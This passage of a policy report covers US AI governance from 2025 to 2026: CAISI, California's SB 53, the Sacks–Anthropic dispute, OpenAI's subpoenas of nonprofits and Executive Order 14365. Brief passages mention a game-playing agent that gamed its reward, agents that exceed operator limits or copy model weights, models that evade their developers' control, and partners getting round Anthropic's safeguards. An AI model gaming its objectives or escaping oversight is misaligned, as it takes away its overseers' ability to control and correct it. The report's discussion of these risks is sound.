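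The practical requirements were mild compared with this language. Vendors could meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), its specifications or its test results. OMB had to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Edwards (2026) reported in *White House AI Action Plan* that OMB issued its guidance in December 2025 and kept this limit on demanding weights.

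### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

On 3 June 2025, seven weeks before the plan came out, the Department of Commerce (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The office would carry out much of the plan's work on dangerous models. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. His complaint did not fit the Institute, which had never had the power to censor or regulate anyone.

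Much of the office's work stayed the same. CAISI remained inside NIST and would still sign voluntary testing agreements with developers. It would evaluate models for what the Department of Commerce called "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These resemble two of the three dangers in Biden's order. The list omitted the third, a model that evades human control, though the words "such as" did not rule it out.

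The new mission also placed more weight on foreign rivals and serving industry. CAISI would be companies' main government contact for testing. It would compare American systems with those of adversaries and look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models. It would also defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, an awkward task for an office meant to judge those companies' products impartially.

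Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the safety groups then fighting the moratorium, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), in an opinion article republished by Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. The list of tasks supports MacKenzie on weapons and cyberattacks, and Carvao on the office's attitude to regulation. Lutnick announced no staff cuts, but the Institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left in February, and its later leadership troubles were much worse.

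### What safety advocates got

The White House gave CAISI a central role in the plan. It wrote that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including in cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. CAISI would lead evaluations of frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers, and federal agencies would prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers.

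The plan also acknowledged a problem that safety researchers had described for years, that the people who build frontier systems often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposed a programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, on three subjects:

- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model
- control, meaning ways to keep a system within the limits its operators set
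- robustness against inputs designed to make a model fail

The White House proposed stricter screening of synthetic DNA to guard against biological weapons. Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and a malicious customer might use it to build a pathogen. Suppliers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who is buying. The White House wanted every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that did both, and wanted this requirement enforced rather than left to "voluntary attestation". It also wanted suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, so that a customer refused by one company could not simply order from another.

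The plan told NIST to work with industry to include AI in the standards and equipment of teams that respond to cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would revise its instructions to other agencies to cover AI too. The plan also called for data centres that could withstand attacks by foreign governments and for ways to verify the location of advanced chips. These measures could help stop a hostile state from stealing a powerful model or training its own.

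The plan uses almost none of the safety movement's language. The terms "AI safety" and "extinction" do not appear in it. CAISI is supposed to check Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points", a use of "alignment" unrelated to the research field of that name. The White House presented testing as a way to protect national security and to make AI reliable enough for the armed forces.

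The larger difference from Biden's order was that frontier developers no longer had to report anything. Their cooperation with CAISI would be voluntary, and the plan's strictest safety requirement, on DNA screening, applied to research institutions. Safety advocates kept much of their research programme but lost the legal requirements on developers that many of them considered essential.

The administration kept CAISI and included interpretability in the plan, probably because defence officials had their own uses for both. These choices are difficult to explain as a simple backlash against the advocates. The administration seems to have objected to binding rules and to the word "safety", which Vance had used pejoratively in Paris.

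### Reactions

Industry was enthusiastic about the plan. The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, has praise from the chip designer Arm, the chief executives' association Business Roundtable, and Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, who called the plan "quite strong" and liked its focus on the benefits of AI. Anthropic also welcomed much of it, including model testing, but kept asking for transparency rules for frontier developers and opposing a ban on state AI laws.

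The funding provision divided opinion most. Alliance for the Future's *A Win for Innovation* called it a meaningful step against "regulatory fragmentation". The group had formed to oppose what it regarded as panic about AI, so its approval links the provision to the campaign against safety advocates more directly than anything in the plan.

Civil liberties groups thought the provision threatened state protections of every kind. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told CFO Dive that it was so broad that "a whole slew of funding" might be at risk. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said the provision left both states and technology companies in "extraordinary regulatory uncertainty", according to Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan*. His point about companies undercut the main argument for federal action, that industry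 needed predictable rules.

Legal critics also objected to the method. An article in Just Security explained that Congress normally uses federal money to persuade states to adopt national standards, whereas the White House wanted to pay states not to act. Tech Policy Press published a similar complaint that neither the moratorium nor the plan would replace the protections it displaced. It also reported the view that few if any grants were "AI-related", so the provision might have little effect. The plan's text supports this view, but a state with a tight budget might still drop a bill rather than risk losing funds.

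### What agencies had done by late 2026

The Wilson Center, a Washington research institution, checked the plan's 103 recommendations against public records up to 27 August 2026. Its report, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), found that the administration had completed seven and partly carried out 54. Work on nine was in progress, and the researchers could not verify the remaining 33. They counted a recommendation as completed if an agency had produced a public output, such as guidance, whether or not it had any effect. Some of the unverified work may have been secret.

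The plan's proposals against state AI laws made progress. Trump's December 2025 order set up a process for identifying state laws to challenge, and in January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force to sue states.

DNA screening did not advance as far. Rules from 2024 already required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that attested to screening their orders. The plan went further by asking for enforcement and a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, but the Wilson Center found no new government-wide system with that enforcement and no mechanism for sharing the information.

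CAISI published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment, made with Britain's AI Security Institute, of the cyber abilities of a third, Kimi K3. The evaluations show that the office could do technical work, but they gave the public no information about the American models it was also required to test under the plan. In July 2026, NIST separately opened a platform that grades models on data their developers have not seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

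The Associated Press (2026) reported in November that the administration had hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days, and that his replacement had resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was serving as acting director. CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart received. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

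The administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others hoped that closer ties to the president would bring it more money and attention.

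In June 2026 the White House used a temporary export control, rather than voluntary cooperation, to limit foreigners' access to a new Anthropic model after some of the company's partners found ways around its safeguards, according to the Wilson Center. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, judged that the administration's response to security threats had "veered" from the plan and created uncertainty in the market.

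The plan's recommendation on incident response led to a document much closer to safety advocates' original worries than the plan itself. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices cover cases in which an agent takes significant actions that break the limits set for it, without instructions from its operator or an attacker. They advise companies to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, to restrict agents' ability to copy model weights, and to be able to shut agents down quickly. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that NIST presented the document as progress on the Action Plan.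 The plan's passage on incident response, however, mentioned only system failures and cybersecurity, not agents that escape control.

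## Attacks on Anthropic and on safety funders, from August 2025

The AI Action Plan set no binding federal safety rules for frontier developers, but California soon passed its own. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing Scott Wiener's SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the law publicly. Two weeks after the signing, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. In November he attacked the donors who finance AI safety work. Since at least August, OpenAI had, for separate reasons, been sending subpoenas to nonprofits that criticised it.

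### What SB 53 requires

After the 2024 veto, Newsom appointed a working group on frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, was one of its three leaders. The group published its report in June 2025, and Wiener built the new bill around some of its recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "very light-touch" in *SB 53* (2025).

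The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the figure used in SB 1047 and Biden's order. Most of the duties apply only if the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, protect model weights and respond to incidents. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

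The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties. They must publish a short report on each model, including its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger.

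| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power | More than 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban, but large developers must follow their own framework |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
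| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 lets each company set its own safety standard, so a developer that writes a vague framework has little to violate. The Assembly committee listed several concessions to the bill's opponents, including the removal of audits planned from 2030. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. For a company just above the new threshold, the maximum penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

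Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, becoming the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. It said it would have preferred a federal law but could not wait for one, and it praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also wanted the state to require more detail about safety tests and to let regulators update the rules. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both technology industry groups, opposed the bill.

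### The exchange of October 2025

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who runs its policy work, had given a speech at a conference in Berkeley and published it on 13 October. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark said that people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature".

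Clark supported the metaphor with an example from 2016, when he and Dario Amodei, then colleagues at OpenAI, described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling to collect points, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. Clark thought language models trained to be helpful could go wrong in the same way, by pursuing a goal that only roughly matched what their makers wanted. He added that Anthropic's latest model sometimes behaved as though it knew it was a tool, and that AI systems were starting to write parts of the code for their successors.

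His policy proposals were much milder than his language. He urged the public to force companies to publish data on employment, mental health and misaligned systems, and he did not ask for licences or mention SB 53. But he said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", a remark that a suspicious reader could take as a strategy.

Sacks replied on X the next day. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quoted him as saying that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also said it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

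Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He compared disclosure rules to labels on food and medicine, and argued that modest rules now could prevent the kind of harsh reaction that held back nuclear power.

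Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a prominent Democratic donor, then defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". He disclosed that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in the company. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Sacks responded by attacking Hoffman's political activity, calling him "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and that Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, endorsed the reply.

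Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei 2025), which did not name Sacks. He quoted Vice President Vance approvingly and listed what Anthropic and the administration had done together. He said the company had opposed only one provision of Trump's budget bill, the moratorium, and that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were customers. He also denied that Claude was unusually biased to the left. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* interpreted the statement as an attempt to calm investors.

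### Anthropic's interests and its lobbying record

Anthropic is a very large business with a direct interest in AI law. Amodei put its annualised revenue at $7 billion in October 2025, fourteen times the SB 53 threshold. By August 2026 the figure was reportedly $65 billion, investors had valued the company at $965 billion, and it was preparing to go public, according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026). Its reputation for caution also has commercial value, and Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that Anthropic's lobbying may help it recruit researchers who care about safety.

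Sacks was wrong to hold Anthropic mainly responsible for the wave of state laws. States were passing AI laws on subjects such as deepfakes and hiring well before SB 53. The nonprofits Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, and the state senate passed an earlier version by 37 votes to 0 before Anthropic endorsed the bill.

But Anthropic did influence the law. Amodei wrote that the company had proposed an early version of the revenue exemption. In his 2024 letter on SB 1047, he had called the bill's requirement for published safety protocols "a major improvement, with very little downside", according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). SB 53 kept that requirement and dropped most of the rest of SB 1047. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another of the working group's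 leaders, later agreed to join Anthropic as its first chief global affairs officer. Critics can fairly ask about the appointment, though it doesn't show that he favoured the company in 2025.

The exemption makes it hard to argue that Anthropic wanted SB 53 in order to keep startups out of the market. SB 1047 would have applied in full to a young company training a rival to the best models, but under SB 53 that company would have to do little more than publish basic facts and report incidents until its revenue passed $500 million.

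A better version of the charge is that the law protects Anthropic from being undercut by large rivals that save time and money on safety reports. Anthropic said the law would "formalize practices" that it and other leading developers already followed, so complying would cost it little. It also warned that, without a law, competition could tempt companies to disclose less. The protection is a real commercial benefit, but the public also gets the reports, and rivals can get the same protection by publishing what Anthropic publishes.

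Anthropic's position on chips fits its commercial interest more closely. In the October statement, Amodei said that the real threat to American leadership was selling advanced chips to China, and added that Anthropic had given up revenue by refusing to sell its services to companies under Chinese control. But Chinese developers are also Anthropic's competitors, and a chip shortage would slow them down. Sacks did not mention export controls in his 14 October post, perhaps because the controls protect American companies from foreign rivals, so startups have less reason to resent them.

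Anthropic's size and interests don't show that its leaders are insincere. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) concluded after years of covering corporate claims that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quoted Liron Shapira, a safety commentator, who accepted that Anthropic's staff were worried but called its mission hypocritical, because a safety-minded company that builds powerful AI makes it seem acceptable for everyone to do so. Unlike Sacks, who thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger, Shapira thinks it acts as though the danger were smaller than it is.

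Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House post. Kahn reported that the investor Gavin Baker had claimed on Sacks's podcast that he had heard second-hand that Amodei expected Anthropic to become perhaps the only private company in the world. An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks called the alleged remark hubristic and warned that a regulatory agency, a "DMV for AI", would make new models wait in long queues for approval. He said Amodei considered frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's own side considered it "too powerful to centralize".

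Amodei answered that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slowed frontier companies, including itself, and gave smaller competitors an advantage. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing, but denied that this meant only one or a few companies would survive. The capture argument is stronger against an approval agency, or against licensing in 2023, than against SB 53, which doesn't require anyone to get permission to release a model.

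### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks broadened his attack from Anthropic to its supposed allies. On X he blamed the American public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a network of effective altruist billionaires. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's estimate of more than $1 billion in grants. The donors she traced included Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried.

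Sacks's evidence that this "propaganda money" had changed public opinion was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the two countries also differ in their media, labour markets and recent economic growth, and in how freely people criticise official priorities. To show that the donors caused the gap, Sacks would have needed evidence that American opinion of AI worsened as their spending rose, or that people exposed to the groups' messages became more hostile to AI.

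Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the campaign Sacks described has been ineffective, since it has spent heavily on warnings of extinction and most people worry about other things. Amodei later blamed the public's mood on "a crisis of trust" and said AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised, though he too had a reason to deny that warnings like his were responsible.

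Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also wanted AI's benefits. Weiss-Blatt called the field a top-down movement rather than a grassroots one. But hundreds of university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs can share a funder without following a common plan.

Without a claim that the donors were seeking profit, Sacks's charge is a complaint that a few rich people have too much influence over public debate. That would be fair even if every donor were sincere, and it applies equally to the investors who pay for campaigns against AI regulation.

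### Reports on fellowships

The Washington Examiner pursued the donor charge in two articles in late 2025. The first was about the Horizon fellows whom Politico had written about in 2023. The paper counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also reported that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original grant for the programme.

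The article's main new subject was chip exports. According to Horizon's profiles, one fellow had supported export controls while working for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had studied the controls at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a fellow before introducing the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would have given American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had helped with it, and Horizon said host offices decide what fellows work on. Many Republicans wanted to keep chips from China for military reasons, so Banks may not have needed persuading.

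The Examiner had better evidence about RAND, a research organisation that Open Philanthropy also funded. In October 2023 RAND's head, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" expected the following week. Leaders sometimes exaggerate their influence to their own staff, but this claim to have shaped Biden's policy is more direct than any that Politico attributed to a fellow.

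The second article, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, examined the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, the *Guardian* and NBC News. It named Open Philanthropy as Tarbell's largest donor and reported that the number of fellows had grown from seven in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Tarbell said that neither it nor its donors controlled what fellows wrote.

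The Examiner listed the fellows' subjects as evidence that the money affected coverage. They included chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, and data centres' energy use. Most of these are ordinary topics for a technology reporter, and several concern AI ethics more than catastrophic risk. Without a comparison with other reporters at the same outlets, the list can't show that the fellowship changed what anyone wrote. The donors probably did increase the amount of AI reporting, since they paid for journalists whom struggling newsrooms might not have hired.

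### OpenAI's subpoenas

One of the articles the Examiner criticised was about OpenAI, which had subpoenaed several of its nonprofit critics during a lawsuit against Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company's restructuring. In counterclaims filed in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of making a "fake takeover bid" to disrupt its future and asked the court to stop his attacks. The company then looked for evidence that Musk or other competitors were behind the groups that criticised it.

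In early August OpenAI served two subpoenas on Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that one was addressed to the organisation and the other to him personally. In Calvin's account, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #15*, he and his wife were sitting down to dinner when a sheriff's deputy knocked on the door. OpenAI wanted documents about any part Musk had played in founding Encode, and any communications with Musk or Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said there were none.

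Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, received a similar demand at his home in Oklahoma. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) quoted his complaint that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring. Johnston wrote that he would have answered "man I wish" if the company had just asked whether Musk funded him.

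In October, after SB 53 became law, Calvin published his account and accused OpenAI of intimidation. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits had been subpoenaed. This appears to be the article that the Examiner attributed to a Tarbell fellow. The Future of Life Institute, a Tarbell donor, was among the groups accusing OpenAI, and NBC disclosed the connection.

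Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had made itself part of the case by supporting Musk. Encode had filed a brief backing some of Musk's arguments. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Kwon said the company was looking for conflicts of interest, that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but only sent comments on harmonising it with other standards.

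Kwon's explanation is reasonable for Encode but much weaker for the Midas Project. OpenAI could have found out who funded the group without seeing everything it had said to journalists and legislators. The demand also did damage, whatever its purpose. Johnston said in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that every insurer he approached had refused to cover his group against legal costs, at least one because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

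The recipients have not shown that OpenAI meant to stop SB 53. Calvin had reason to be suspicious because he received his subpoenas while the legislature was considering the bill, but the Musk case was under way at the same time. OpenAI was also fighting for its corporate structure, which mattered far more to it than a law it later said it could "live with". The subpoenas are therefore better evidence of how OpenAI treats critics who threaten its business than of hostility to AI safety as a cause.

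### What officials said they opposed

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who helped write the AI Action Plan, attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" in the same week as Sacks's first post. According to Nolan, Krishnan believed that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally been allied with the left and were angry about losing influence. He accused them of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California.

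Trump's January 2025 orders and the Republican platform had not mentioned AI safety advocates, and Cruz had not named them when he explained the moratorium's defeat. Krishnan and Sacks explicitly objected to the advocates and their influence, within three weeks of the first state law that safety advocates had sponsored against catastrophic AI risks. By the tests of target and timing, this is the best evidence so far that the advocates' success provoked a reaction.

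The two men lost nothing by making these statements, however. In July they had lost the moratorium fight to a coalition that included many Republicans. A network of effective altruist billionaires was much easier to attack in front of a Republican audience. Sacks had also supported the moratorium before SB 53 became law, and Axios pointed out that he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology interests. He may really dislike the advocates, but he would probably have opposed state AI laws anyway.

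Party loyalty also played a part. Amodei had supported Kamala Harris in 2024 and compared Trump to a "feudal warlord". Sacks said Anthropic had chosen to present itself as "a foe of the Trump administration". Krishnan was less accurate in describing the whole safety lobby as allied with the left. Horizon had placed more fellows with Republicans than with Democrats, and Amodei cited Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley in support of his position on chips. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported that Amodei had spoken in favour of the administration's light approach to regulation in September.

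The administration was still buying from Anthropic in the autumn of 2025, while its officials were denouncing the company. The Defense Department had awarded Anthropic a two-year, $200 million agreement in July, and Claude was running on classified government networks. Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic and cited the White House's recent approval of its app for government use. In 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic openly clashed over the company's limits on military use of its models. That dispute was about what a customer may do with a product it has bought, and it could have arisen with a supplier that had never lobbied for an AI law.

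## The executive order against state AI laws and its results, November 2025 to late 2026

In November 2025, less than five months after the Senate struck the moratorium from the budget bill, Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this military policy bill every year, and members often accept provisions they dislike rather than vote against the armed forces. When the attempt failed, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing federal agencies to sue states, withhold money from them and look for ways to override their laws without a new statute.

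### The defence bill

David Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the effort. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) cited people familiar with the discussions, who said the two men hoped to prevent regulation in New York and California. Frontier safety laws were probably among their targets, since California had enacted SB 53 in September and New York's governor was deciding whether to sign the RAISE Act. But both states were also regulating AI in many other ways.

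On 18 November Trump wrote on his social network that "overregulation by the States" threatened investment in AI. The Decoder's *Trump drafts executive order to block states* reports that he then said at an investment forum that the country should not have "50 different AI laws" and that he wanted to stop the spread of "woke" ideology in technology. None of these complaints was about safety advocates.

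Many of the Republicans who had opposed the moratorium also opposed this provision. Senator Josh Hawley called it "terrible" and Marjorie Taylor Greene insisted that states must keep the right to make their own AI laws, Quartz reported. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas objected too. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

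Like the moratorium, the proposal would have overridden most state AI laws without adding any federal rules, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). But Congress did legislate on AI in the same bill. The version that became law has a title on AI and other emerging technologies, and more AI provisions elsewhere in its 1,259 pages, according to Kraus's *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026).

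Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group that had fought the moratorium, credited a coalition of state legislators, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers with getting preemption dropped from the NDAA (MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*). The group had an interest in making the opposition look broad, but the Republican objections support its account.

### The leaked draft and the final order

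The White House had prepared an alternative, a six-page draft order called "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", which officials circulated on 19 November. The copy Fox News saw was labelled "Deliberative / Predecisional / Draft", according to *Trump administration eyes sweeping federal power over AI, draft order shows* (Macias, 2025). DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) reports that the White House apparently put the order on hold after the draft leaked. Trump signed a revised version on 11 December, after the attempt to use the defence bill had failed.

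The draft attacked California's law on catastrophic AI risk, which the post *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* identifies as SB 53. According to a transcription posted as *Rumored Trump EO*, the draft called it a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" based on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. The draft also criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, and blamed such laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy".

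That phrase closely resembles Sacks's October accusation that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks was also to have a role in most of the agency work under the order, according to a summary described in Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025). Evidently, he or someone who shared his view had turned his complaint about one company into a reason for federal action.

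The final text, the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), omits the draft's attack on SB 53 and its accusation of regulatory capture. It names only one state law, Colorado's. Much of the rest is nearly identical to the draft.

| | Draft, November 2025 | Final order, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws criticised by name or description | SB 53 and Colorado's discrimination law | Colorado's discrimination law |
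| People blamed for state laws | Proponents of "fear-based regulatory capture" | None |
| Laws that could cost a state broadband money | Any that the Commerce Department identified as conflicting with federal policy | "Onerous" laws that the department identified |
| Topics exempt from the proposed federal statute | None | Child safety, data-centre infrastructure, and states' own use of AI |
| Challenge to laws that compel disclosure | Yes | Yes |
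| Possible federal disclosure standard that would override state ones | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 consists mostly of disclosure duties, so the last two rows matter more to it than the deleted sentence. Trump still told officials to look for laws that forced AI developers to "disclose or report information" in violation of the Constitution, and to consider a federal standard that would replace conflicting state ones. *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (Governor of California, 2025) lists the state's laws on frontier models and catastrophic harms among those under threat, along with its laws on deepfakes, robocalls and performers' likenesses.

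The draft is the strongest documentary evidence that the advocates' success helped provoke federal action. Less than two months after Newsom signed the first state law aimed at catastrophic AI risks, the draft named that law and blamed the people thought responsible for it. Because the draft was internal, the attack is harder to dismiss as a performance for voters, though Trump would eventually publish the text.

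The draft is weaker evidence that the order would not have existed without SB 53. The draft also criticized the more than 1,000 state AI bills and Colorado's law, an effort that safety advocates had not led. Sacks had supported the moratorium months before SB 53 passed. Cutting two sentences from the draft barely changed the order's practical provisions, so those provisions did not depend on the quarrel with safety advocates. The White House may have cut the sentences because Republican opponents of preemption would more readily dislike an anti-discrimination law than a safety law.

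### Lawsuits against the states

Trump gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. He suggested arguing that a law unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce, was preempted by existing federal regulations, or was otherwise unlawful.

The first ground is the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce even when Congress has not acted. A state may not favour its own businesses over those elsewhere. Courts can also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Hendrix (2025), in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, reported that Transformer's Shakeel Hashim had observed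 that the task force resembled an idea in a recent a16z policy paper on the Commerce Clause. The firm had therefore already developed a legal argument the government could use.

The main difficulty is the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs. The Court upheld the ban and rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its main effects are in other states. SB 53 treats developers in California and Texas alike. A developer can also publish one safety framework for the whole country, so it is hard to call the law's burden excessive. A state law would be easier to challenge if it required a different version of a model from the one required by neighbouring states.

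The second ground was even weaker, since few federal AI regulations existed for a state law to conflict with. Trump's stated policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework could not take their place. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasted the order with airline deregulation and the Clean Air Act, under which Congress itself had limited the states. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that the president had no "free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws without Congress, according to MS NOW's *Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI*. The government can sue a state if it identifies a real constitutional violation.

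The third ground may be the most dangerous for safety laws. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts usually allow states to require plain factual disclosures about a product, but are more suspicious of laws that make companies state opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that parts of a California law on social media reports probably violated the First Amendment, because they made companies explain how they treated subjects such as hate speech. A developer could argue that its view of catastrophic risk is also an opinion. California could answer that SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework and mainly requires developers to disclose what tests they have done.

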